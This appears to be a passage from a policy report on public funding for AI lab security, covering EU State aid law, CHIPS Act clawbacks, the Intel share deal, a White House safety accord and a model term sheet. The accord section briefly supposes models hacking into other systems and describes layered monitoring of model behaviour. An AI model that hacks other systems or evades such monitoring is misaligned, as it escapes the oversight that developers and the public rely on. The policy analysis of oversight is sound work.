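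The US Post Office, for example, supported young airlines by paying them generously to carry mail, and in 1930 the postmaster general steered most routes to a few large companies. After a Senate investigation, President Roosevelt canceled the contracts in 1934 and had the Army fly the mail, and more than ten airmen died in crashes. Congress then restored private contracts with competitive bidding. It also barred mail carriers from ties to aircraft manufacturers, so the company that owned both Boeing and United Airlines had to split up.

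A similar separation for AI would be drastic. Google makes chips, runs data centers and trains models, and it would surely refuse a security grant of a few billion dollars that required it to break itself up. A milder rule seems better suited to a co-built facility, where the danger is that an owner gives its own models the best machines. Zelikow and colleagues mention common carriers, such as railroads, which had legal duties to the public they served. The operator of a subsidized facility could likewise have a duty to serve any qualified developer on the same terms. In the EU, if a technology supplier joins a group that runs one of the new data centers, the hosting agreement must include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

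Governments may not enforce such rules strictly against companies they need. Zelikow and colleagues point out that a government relying on a few private companies has an interest in their profits and ability to attract investment. CNAS warns that the state could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider became too big to fail. A regulator that depended on a single developer's models for defense would find it hard to sue or fine that developer.

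### Choosing recipients fairly

In 1930 the postmaster general wanted to build up a few strong airlines, which was a defensible aim. Officials choosing AI labs could make the same argument for helping companies they already know, or they could leave out a developer they dislike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Excluding a developer would be unfair, and it would also be bad for security because a foreign service could steal from the excluded company.

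The EU is trying to prevent favoritism in how it selects bids for its large AI data centers, which it calls AI gigafactories. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs shared European supercomputers, manages the selection. It tells national governments and the European Commission not to discuss future bids with particular bidders, though governments may consult the whole market. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids against published criteria.

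Those criteria still leave room for judgment, because they include a project's contribution to "strategic autonomy" as well as technical factors such as the quality of the infrastructure. The program also deliberately favors European companies, and an open process can apply that preference consistently without making it neutral. People or companies in the EU must control the lead company in each project.

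### How European law would treat security payments

Unlike the United States, the EU has a general law against subsidies that distort competition. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts these subsidies, known as State aid. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) breaks the definition into several tests. Those tests would apply if, for example, France gave the developer Mistral €500 million for guards and isolated servers.

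| Test | How it would apply to the grant |
|---|---|
| Does the recipient sell goods or services on a market? | Yes, Mistral sells AI services |
| Does a national government decide on the help, and does it use state resources? | Yes to both |
| Does the recipient gain an advantage? | Yes, if it would normally pay for this security itself |
| Does the help favor certain companies? | Yes, only Mistral gets it |
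| Could it affect competition and trade between EU countries? | Yes, Mistral has competitors and customers across the EU |

The grant would almost certainly be State aid. That doesn't make it illegal, but France would have to notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying.

Help in kind can also count as state aid, because the Commission treats free or underpriced services as a use of state resources. According to Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, the important question is whether the state relieves a company of costs it should normally bear. A free penetration test that Mistral could have bought from a security firm would probably qualify. A warning from French intelligence probably wouldn't, because the rules don't cover the state when it acts as a public authority, as the army and police do.

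Airports are the closest precedent for public funding of security. The European Commission's *Infrastructure Analytical Grid for Airport Infrastructure* says that protecting airports against terrorism is a task of the state. Public money for baggage scanners, cameras and fences therefore falls outside the State aid rules, as long as it covers no more than the cost and doesn't unduly discriminate between airports. But if a country's airports normally pay for something themselves, covering the expense for only some of them may be State aid.

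France could argue by analogy that defending AI labs against foreign spies is also a task of the state. Its case would be stronger if it helped every developer that faced the same threat. But AI developers normally pay for their own security, and nobody has established that stopping spies at a private lab is the government's job the way airport security is. Paying only for protection against the most capable states would fit the airport precedent better than paying for a developer's whole security budget.

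### What the gigafactories test

The gigafactory program pays for computing power rather than lab security, but it is a good test of how European governments can put public money into AI under these rules. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for up to seven sites with a headline investment of €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm so far. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) reports that total EU and national funding could reach €10 billion, and private companies would pay the rest.

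Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the public money buys computing time. The EU can spend up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more national governments must at least match that. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU could buy €680 million of computing time and the governments another €680 million. The companies would cover the remaining €2.64 billion, as well as the building and the running costs. Any national spending above the matching amount would have to follow State aid rules.

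National governments have no part in choosing the winners. EuroHPC JU says this supports the "non-imputability of the State," meaning the choice doesn't count as the national government's decision. It warns governments not to limit their support to projects in a single country, because that would give them some control over who gets the money.

A European program to secure labs could copy this method by buying protected computing time through an open competition. The price could include the security, and the tender already requires extra protection for sensitive work such as defense research. But this wouldn't protect copies of a model stored elsewhere, and a government that wanted to help one national developer would have to give up control over who won.

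Only large groups can bid in the program, too, because a medium site must eventually have the equivalent of at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and a large one 100,000. In a March letter about the selection, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, argued that flexible schedules would let many more companies take part and reduce their financial risk. The final rules let a medium site open with 25,000 chips. The results aren't in yet. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) was still open after an extension in November, and the last deadline it lists is in February 2027.

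American subsidies could also face scrutiny under EU rules. Since 2023, the European Commission has been able to investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition in the EU. An American developer with a large security grant might have to disclose it when bidding for a very large public contract there.

### When rivals work together on security

Many of the proposals require developers to cooperate, but American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. CNAS wants the government to explain when AI companies may coordinate and share information for safety.

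Sharing clues about hackers carries little antitrust risk. A 2015 law exempted it from antitrust claims, though the law is temporary and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. The exemption doesn't let competitors exchange prices or costs, which could be a problem for companies planning to build a facility together. They could give their figures to a government agency or an outside accountant instead. Joint research is also fairly safe. Under a 1984 law, courts have to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and a registered venture that loses in court pays only actual damages instead of triple.

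Common standards are riskier, because the companies that write them could choose requirements that only they can meet. An industry group that shared threat information only with its largest members would also disadvantage the smaller ones.

The hardest case is an agreement among developers to all accept slower research for the sake of security, which would let them escape their prisoner's dilemma. It would also delay their products, so customers could challenge it as a restriction of competition. Supporters could argue that the agreement protects the public, but American courts have usually been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for competing less. A law requiring the same security from every developer would avoid this problem because the developers wouldn't have to agree on anything.

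### Ways to limit the damage

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open access to shared facilities | Small developers get protection they couldn't build alone | Each new user gives spies another way in |
| Published eligibility tests | Officials find it harder to favor friends | Companies may adjust their models or claims to qualify |
| Help that depends on risk, not size | Small developers with dangerous models qualify | Someone has to measure the risk reliably |
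| Free release of publicly funded tools | Every developer can use them, including open-weight ones | Attackers and foreign rivals may benefit too |

Open access works best with limits. The EU gives smaller companies free computing time for private innovation work, and officials must step in if one type of user gets far more or less than demand would justify. Gigafactory operators also have to screen everyone who asks for access. An SL5 site would need much stricter screening and strong barriers between developers' weights, so it could probably serve only a few developers at a time. Published admission rules and a waiting list would be fairer than private negotiation.

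A government could publish its eligibility rules without helping spies much, because the rules needn't reveal how a lab protects itself. They could list the abilities that qualify a model and the security a developer must already have. The government could also give rejected applicants a right to appeal. The details of tests for hacking or biology abilities could stay secret if independent experts checked that officials applied them evenly. Help could increase with the danger of the model, up to a fixed amount per developer, so that a company wouldn't get more just for having more buildings.

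The simplest remedy is to release research and software for free, since extra copies cost almost nothing. American contractors can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, so an agency that wanted everyone to be able to use the results would have to settle the patent rights in the contract. It might also have to keep a few tools secret, such as those that detect a particular foreign intelligence service's methods. But even a free tool takes skilled people to use, and a small developer may need an engineer from the agency more than it needs the software.

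## What governments could ask for in return

Besides requiring developers to share publicly funded tools, a government could ask for stronger security, more safety research or a share of the profits in return for its help. LawAI lists conditions on federal funding among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act and export controls. But a developer can refuse the help, so officials can't ask for more than the developer thinks the help is worth.

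### How much the help can buy

In the earlier invented example, an 80 percent matching grant cut the developer's expected cost from $3.47 billion to $1.80 billion. The developer would therefore accept conditions that cost it up to $1.67 billion, but no more. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of help.

| Help in the worked example | Cost to taxpayers | Most expensive conditions the developer would accept |
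|---|---|---|
| 80% matching grant | $3.2 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 80% matching grant above a $1.24 billion baseline | $2.2 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Intelligence about hidden attack methods | Probably small | $1.19 billion |

A baseline saves taxpayers money but leaves the government less room to set other conditions, because the developer gains less from the deal. Secret intelligence looks like the best bargain, but its value in the table assumes that half of all attacks use methods only an intelligence agency can recognize.

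A developer also needs a reason to keep its promises once it has the money. Suppose it received $500 million, would have to repay all of it if caught breaking a condition, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. The expected penalty is $150 million, so it would still break any condition that cost more than that to keep. Releasing a major model a month early could easily be worth more. Expensive conditions, such as long delays, therefore need to be backed by law.

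### The main conditions

| Purpose | Condition | How officials would check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Reach SL4 by a set date | Inspect against a written standard, then attack the systems | Payments stop until the developer passes |
| Security | Accept unannounced test attacks | Start an attack after telling only a few executives | A refusal counts as a failed test |
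| Security | Report thefts and serious intrusions within 72 hours | Compare reports with network records and test attacks | Repayment for hiding an intrusion |
| Safety | Allow outside evaluation before release | Confirm that evaluators tested the version on sale | Payments stop and officials publish the breach |
| Safety | Reserve computing power for safety research | Audit usage records | The developer makes up the shortfall, plus a penalty |
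| Safety | Limit certain uses or releases | Check products and inspect records of internal use | Help ends, or a court orders compliance |
| Financial | Repay the money | Read audited accounts | Interest, then a lawsuit |
| Financial | Share unexpectedly high profits | Compare audited results with a forecast | Interest, then a lawsuit |
| Financial | Give the government shares | Check the share register | A lawsuit for the shares or their value |

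Governments could reasonably demand that labs reach SL4 by a set date. It's too early to demand the same for SL5, because nobody knows how to build it, but governments could set deadlines for parts of it, such as a working prototype of tamper-resistant equipment.

Unannounced test attacks could interrupt a service that hospitals or banks rely on, so the government and the company would have to agree in advance which systems are off limits. A few people at the company would also need a secure way to confirm that an intruder works for the government, because a real spy could pretend to be a tester.

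Incident reporting is the hardest security condition to check, since officials can't see an intrusion that nobody reports. Test attacks help too, because officials will know if the company's staff detect the government's hackers and don't report them. Governments should penalize companies for hiding intrusions, not for suffering them, or security teams will have a reason not to look very hard.

Reports could also cover what models do inside a company. Fist and colleagues describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require reports on some models that developers use only internally. For example, a developer would have to report a model that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

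### Buying safety work directly

The June executive order on model testing is a starting point for outside evaluation. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, agencies that examine a model must meet requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But the order's 30-day window is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer that kept a model for its own use might never trigger it. A funding condition could also cover those models.

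Governments could also require a public summary of the results. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they left out other frontier developers.

Zelikow and colleagues think companies shouldn't evaluate themselves but accept that agencies may lack the staff and equipment to do all the testing. A mix of government and private evaluators seems sensible, provided the developer can't choose the one that's easiest to satisfy.

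A developer can easily promise to reserve computing power for safety research, but the promise is hard to verify. If it agreed to use 10 percent of its computing power this way, it could relabel work it had already planned as safety research, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI instead contract directly with developers for specific work. The contracts could fund computing power for alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended. They could also fund technology for controlling models and verifying how developers use computing power, or stronger teams to monitor the models. CAISI would place some of its staff inside the companies to check whether the work was really being done. If a developer didn't deliver, CAISI could withhold payment, which is simpler than recovering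 a grant.

The obstacle is money. The proposed minimum of $84 million a year for CAISI would have to cover 184 staff and all its other work, as well as any contracts with developers. Even if half went to contracts with four developers, each would get only $10.5 million a year.

Limits on use or release would probably burden developers the most, and officials may disagree about what they want. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's approval. A developer could therefore face one agreement that required it to keep tight control of a dangerous model and another that prevented it from switching the model off.

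### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a good test of how conditions work, because it attached them to large grants for companies that build computer chip factories in the United States. Congress didn't want the money to help China, so recipients can't invest in most chip manufacturing in countries of concern for ten years after an award, according to the Department of Commerce. They also can't take part in certain joint research or technology licensing with foreign entities of concern.

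A recipient that breaks either rule may have to return the entire award with interest (a "clawback"), according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*.

Officials had to define expansion before they could enforce the limit on factories. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) defined it as adding production space that increases an existing facility's capacity by more than five percent. That wording seemed to leave out new factories, which would have defeated the limit's purpose, so officials later corrected it in the Federal Register. Even careful lawyers made this mistake in defining factory expansion, and "adequate protection of model weights" will be harder to define.

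Full repayment is also a blunt penalty, because a company that expanded a Chinese factory by six percent could lose as much as one that doubled it. This may be tolerable for a rule that companies can easily avoid breaking. But security failures are often accidental and vary much more, so a government that could only demand full repayment might ignore most of them.

For awards above $150 million, Commerce also required companies to share part of any cash flow well above their own forecasts. Their total payments couldn't exceed 75 percent of the award. Suppose a company received $1 billion and agreed to share 20 percent of a factory's cash flow above $6 billion. If the factory's cash flow reached $8 billion, the company would pay $400 million, below the $750 million cap.

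Profit-sharing protects taxpayers from subsidizing a factory that would have been very profitable anyway. It would be hard to apply to lab security, because guards and isolated networks don't produce profits of their own. The government would have to take a share of the whole company's profits, most of which have little to do with the grant.

### How Intel's grants became shares

On August 22, 2025, the U.S. government changed its deal with the chip maker Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company would get $5.7 billion of its CHIPS money early and up to $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the government. In return, the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, which Intel put at 9.9 percent of the company.

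The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It generally has to vote as the board recommends, but it may vote freely on some matters, including proposals that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

Intel gave up shares and was released from many of its earlier obligations. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amended grant, dated August 27, Commerce removed the project milestones that Intel had to reach before it was paid, the profit-sharing, and any workforce requirements beyond the law. Commerce kept the limits on expansion and research with certain foreign entities, and Intel could still have to repay the money.

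Most of the conditions that survived were ones Congress had written into the CHIPS Act, while officials could negotiate away terms that existed only in the contract. A government that wants a developer to reach SL4 should therefore write that requirement into law. Otherwise a later administration could trade it for something more attractive, such as shares.

Shares give taxpayers a return if the company does well, but they don't replace milestones, because a shareholder with no right to information can't tell whether a factory is on schedule or a network is secure.

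One part of the Intel deal does work as a penalty. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20. It can use them within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its business making chips for other companies falls below 51 percent. If Intel's shares were then worth $30, the warrants would be worth about $2.4 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. An AI developer could grant similar warrants that the government could use if the developer hid a theft. Because the government would profit from finding that the developer had hidden a theft, someone else should decide whether that had happened.

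Intel warned investors that courts or Congress might later find the deal unauthorized. It also warned that having the American government as a large shareholder could subject it to foreign subsidy rules or other restrictions outside the United States, where it made 76 percent of its sales. An AI developer with many foreign customers would have similar worries, and perhaps greater ones if those customers feared American spying.

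### Public stakes in AI developers

Sanders' plan to take half the developers' stock is the most prominent proposal of this kind from 2026. The administration doesn't appear to have published one.

Paying for security would buy a government only a very small stake in a lab like OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion in September. At that price, the $8.9 billion in the Intel deal would buy about 0.6 percent of the company, and the $3.2 billion grant in the worked example would buy about 0.2 percent. The half stake in Sanders' plan would be worth $700 billion. The cost of security can't justify a stake of that size, so his plan is a proposal about who should own AI.

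### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or other leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

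1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December.

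| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

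The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it created no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," according to Basu.

News accounts of the signing and the December deadlines don't mention the government offering security help in exchange. The White House had offered such help in June, but to any willing company, whether or not it later signed the accord. The four layers are mainly about how models behave, so a company could satisfy them while its weights remained easy to steal.

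The accord suggests that a president can get general promises from developers without paying for them, especially when the companies want to avoid regulation. It is only weak evidence that developers would accept enforceable conditions for free. The accord could still make later conditions easier to check, because each company should already have an outside auditor. The government could offer threat intelligence or test attacks to companies that also let these auditors examine how well they secure their model weights.

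### Limits on what officials can demand

The US Constitution limits funding conditions that affect speech, even when a company could turn down the money. In 1991 the Supreme Court let the government forbid abortion counseling in a family planning program it funded, partly because clinics could still offer the counseling separately with other money. In 2013 the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Under these rulings, the government could decide what its program would pay for but couldn't use the money to control what a group said outside the program.

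By this reasoning, the government could probably decide how people use the copy of a model that it pays to run. It would have much more trouble making a security grant depend on how the developer's public chatbot discusses immigration. The law is less certain for AI than for clinics, because courts haven't clearly settled whether a model's answers are the developer's speech. Conditions about guards, test attacks and reporting thefts should be much safer legally, since they have little to do with anyone's opinions.

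In another case, the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors against retaliation for criticizing officials, though judges also weigh the government's interests. A Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized local officials. A developer that lost a security contract after criticizing the White House could rely on that ruling, but it would have to show that its criticism was the reason.

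Secrecy agreements are a more likely threat to open discussion. In 1980 the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book about the Vietnam War because he hadn't submitted it for review, as his employment agreement required. AI researchers who accept clearances may take on similar duties. A funding agreement should therefore state which information needs review and how quickly officials have to respond.

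Officials should also publish the terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to release the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories also want it developed in the open. Publishing the terms would make it harder to give one company a better deal and would let outsiders tell a condition from private requests like those VandeHei describes.

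Published promises help less if nobody can enforce them. The June executive order and the June memorandum both say, in standard language, that they create no rights a company can enforce against the government, so a developer would need a contract or a statute. Even a contract may not be enough, because contract claims against the government usually go to a court that can award money but rarely orders an agency to keep its side of the deal. Compensation two years later would do little for a developer whose engineers can't enter a secure site and need access quickly. Congress could provide for fast review by an ordinary federal court.

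If conditions had expiry dates, officials would have to justify them again to keep them. The June memorandum includes a limited example. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Sharing threat intelligence is one possible reason for an exception, so a company that quarreled with the Pentagon could have its access to warnings reconsidered every year, even though security help shouldn't depend on such disputes.

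Civilian oversight would separate the agency that judges compliance from the agencies that want to use the models. The NSA's director decides which models the testing program covers, and the agency also wants access to every model. CAISI is a civilian office with testing experience, but in June the Commerce Department wouldn't explain why it had no role in the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Fist and colleagues want Commerce to lead on frontier AI, with the NSA contributing security expertise. That division seems better for a funding program, although the earlier NIST agreements show that civilian control doesn't guarantee openness.

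### A model term sheet

The following terms are an illustration of how a government could combine these ideas in an agreement to fund SL5 work.

| Clause | Terms | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | The developer reaches SL4 at its own expense | Taxpayers would pay for ordinary security |
| 2. Support | The government pays 80% of approved SL5 work, up to a published cap | Developers won't pay to protect the public |
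| 3. Tests | Government hackers may attack twice a year without warning, within agreed limits | The money would buy paperwork |
| 4. Reports | The developer reports serious intrusions within 72 hours, with no penalty for a prompt report | Companies would hide thefts |
| 5. Evaluation | CAISI and an approved outside evaluator get 30 days with each major model, including internal ones | The public would protect models it knows nothing about |
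| 6. Breach | Payments stop if a problem remains after 90 days; hiding a theft means full repayment with interest | Companies would take the money and ignore the terms |
| 7. Independence | Officials can't use the agreement to demand changes to a model's opinions, customers or terms of use | Protection would become control |
| 8. Openness | Officials publish everything except details that would help an attacker | Favored companies would get secret deals |
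| 9. Review | A civilian panel hears appeals within 30 days, and a court can review its decision | Officials would punish critics |
| 10. Expiry | The agreement ends after five years unless Congress renews it | Temporary help would become permanent |

The government receives no shares under these terms, because owning them would give it a financial reason to enforce the rules unfairly. Suppose it owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, and inspectors found a problem serious enough to halt a model. If the halt cut the company's value by 5 percent, the government would lose $2.5 billion. It would also gain if inspectors were harder on a competitor. A duty to vote with the board, as in the Intel deal, wouldn't remove either incentive. An independent fund could hold the shares, but elected officials would still know how their decisions affected the fund's value. Repayment raises money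 with less risk to fair enforcement, since the amount owed doesn't depend on the share price.

Clause 5 conflicts with the purpose of the agreement, because every evaluator is another person a foreign service could bribe. Evaluators could work inside the developer's secure site and take away only their findings. This would slow them down. The developer would also control the equipment they used, so CAISI would need the right to inspect it.

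Clause 7 could conflict with conditions that many safety advocates want. Its ban on demanding changes to a developer's terms of use would stop the Pentagon from using the agreement to remove limits on surveillance, but would also stop a cautious administration from adding them. Congress can still pass a law that applies to every developer, and that seems the better place for such limits.

The five-year limit suits research and test attacks better than buildings. A developer might not move its work into a site with a 20-year life if its right to stay could end after five, especially if it has closed its old site. The agreement could guarantee access for two more years while the developer builds a replacement. That would cost more, but it would also weaken the threat of eviction.

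After a breach, the government should stop paying the lab but keep warning it about foreign hackers. Withdrawing the warnings would make a theft more likely, and the public would bear much of the harm.
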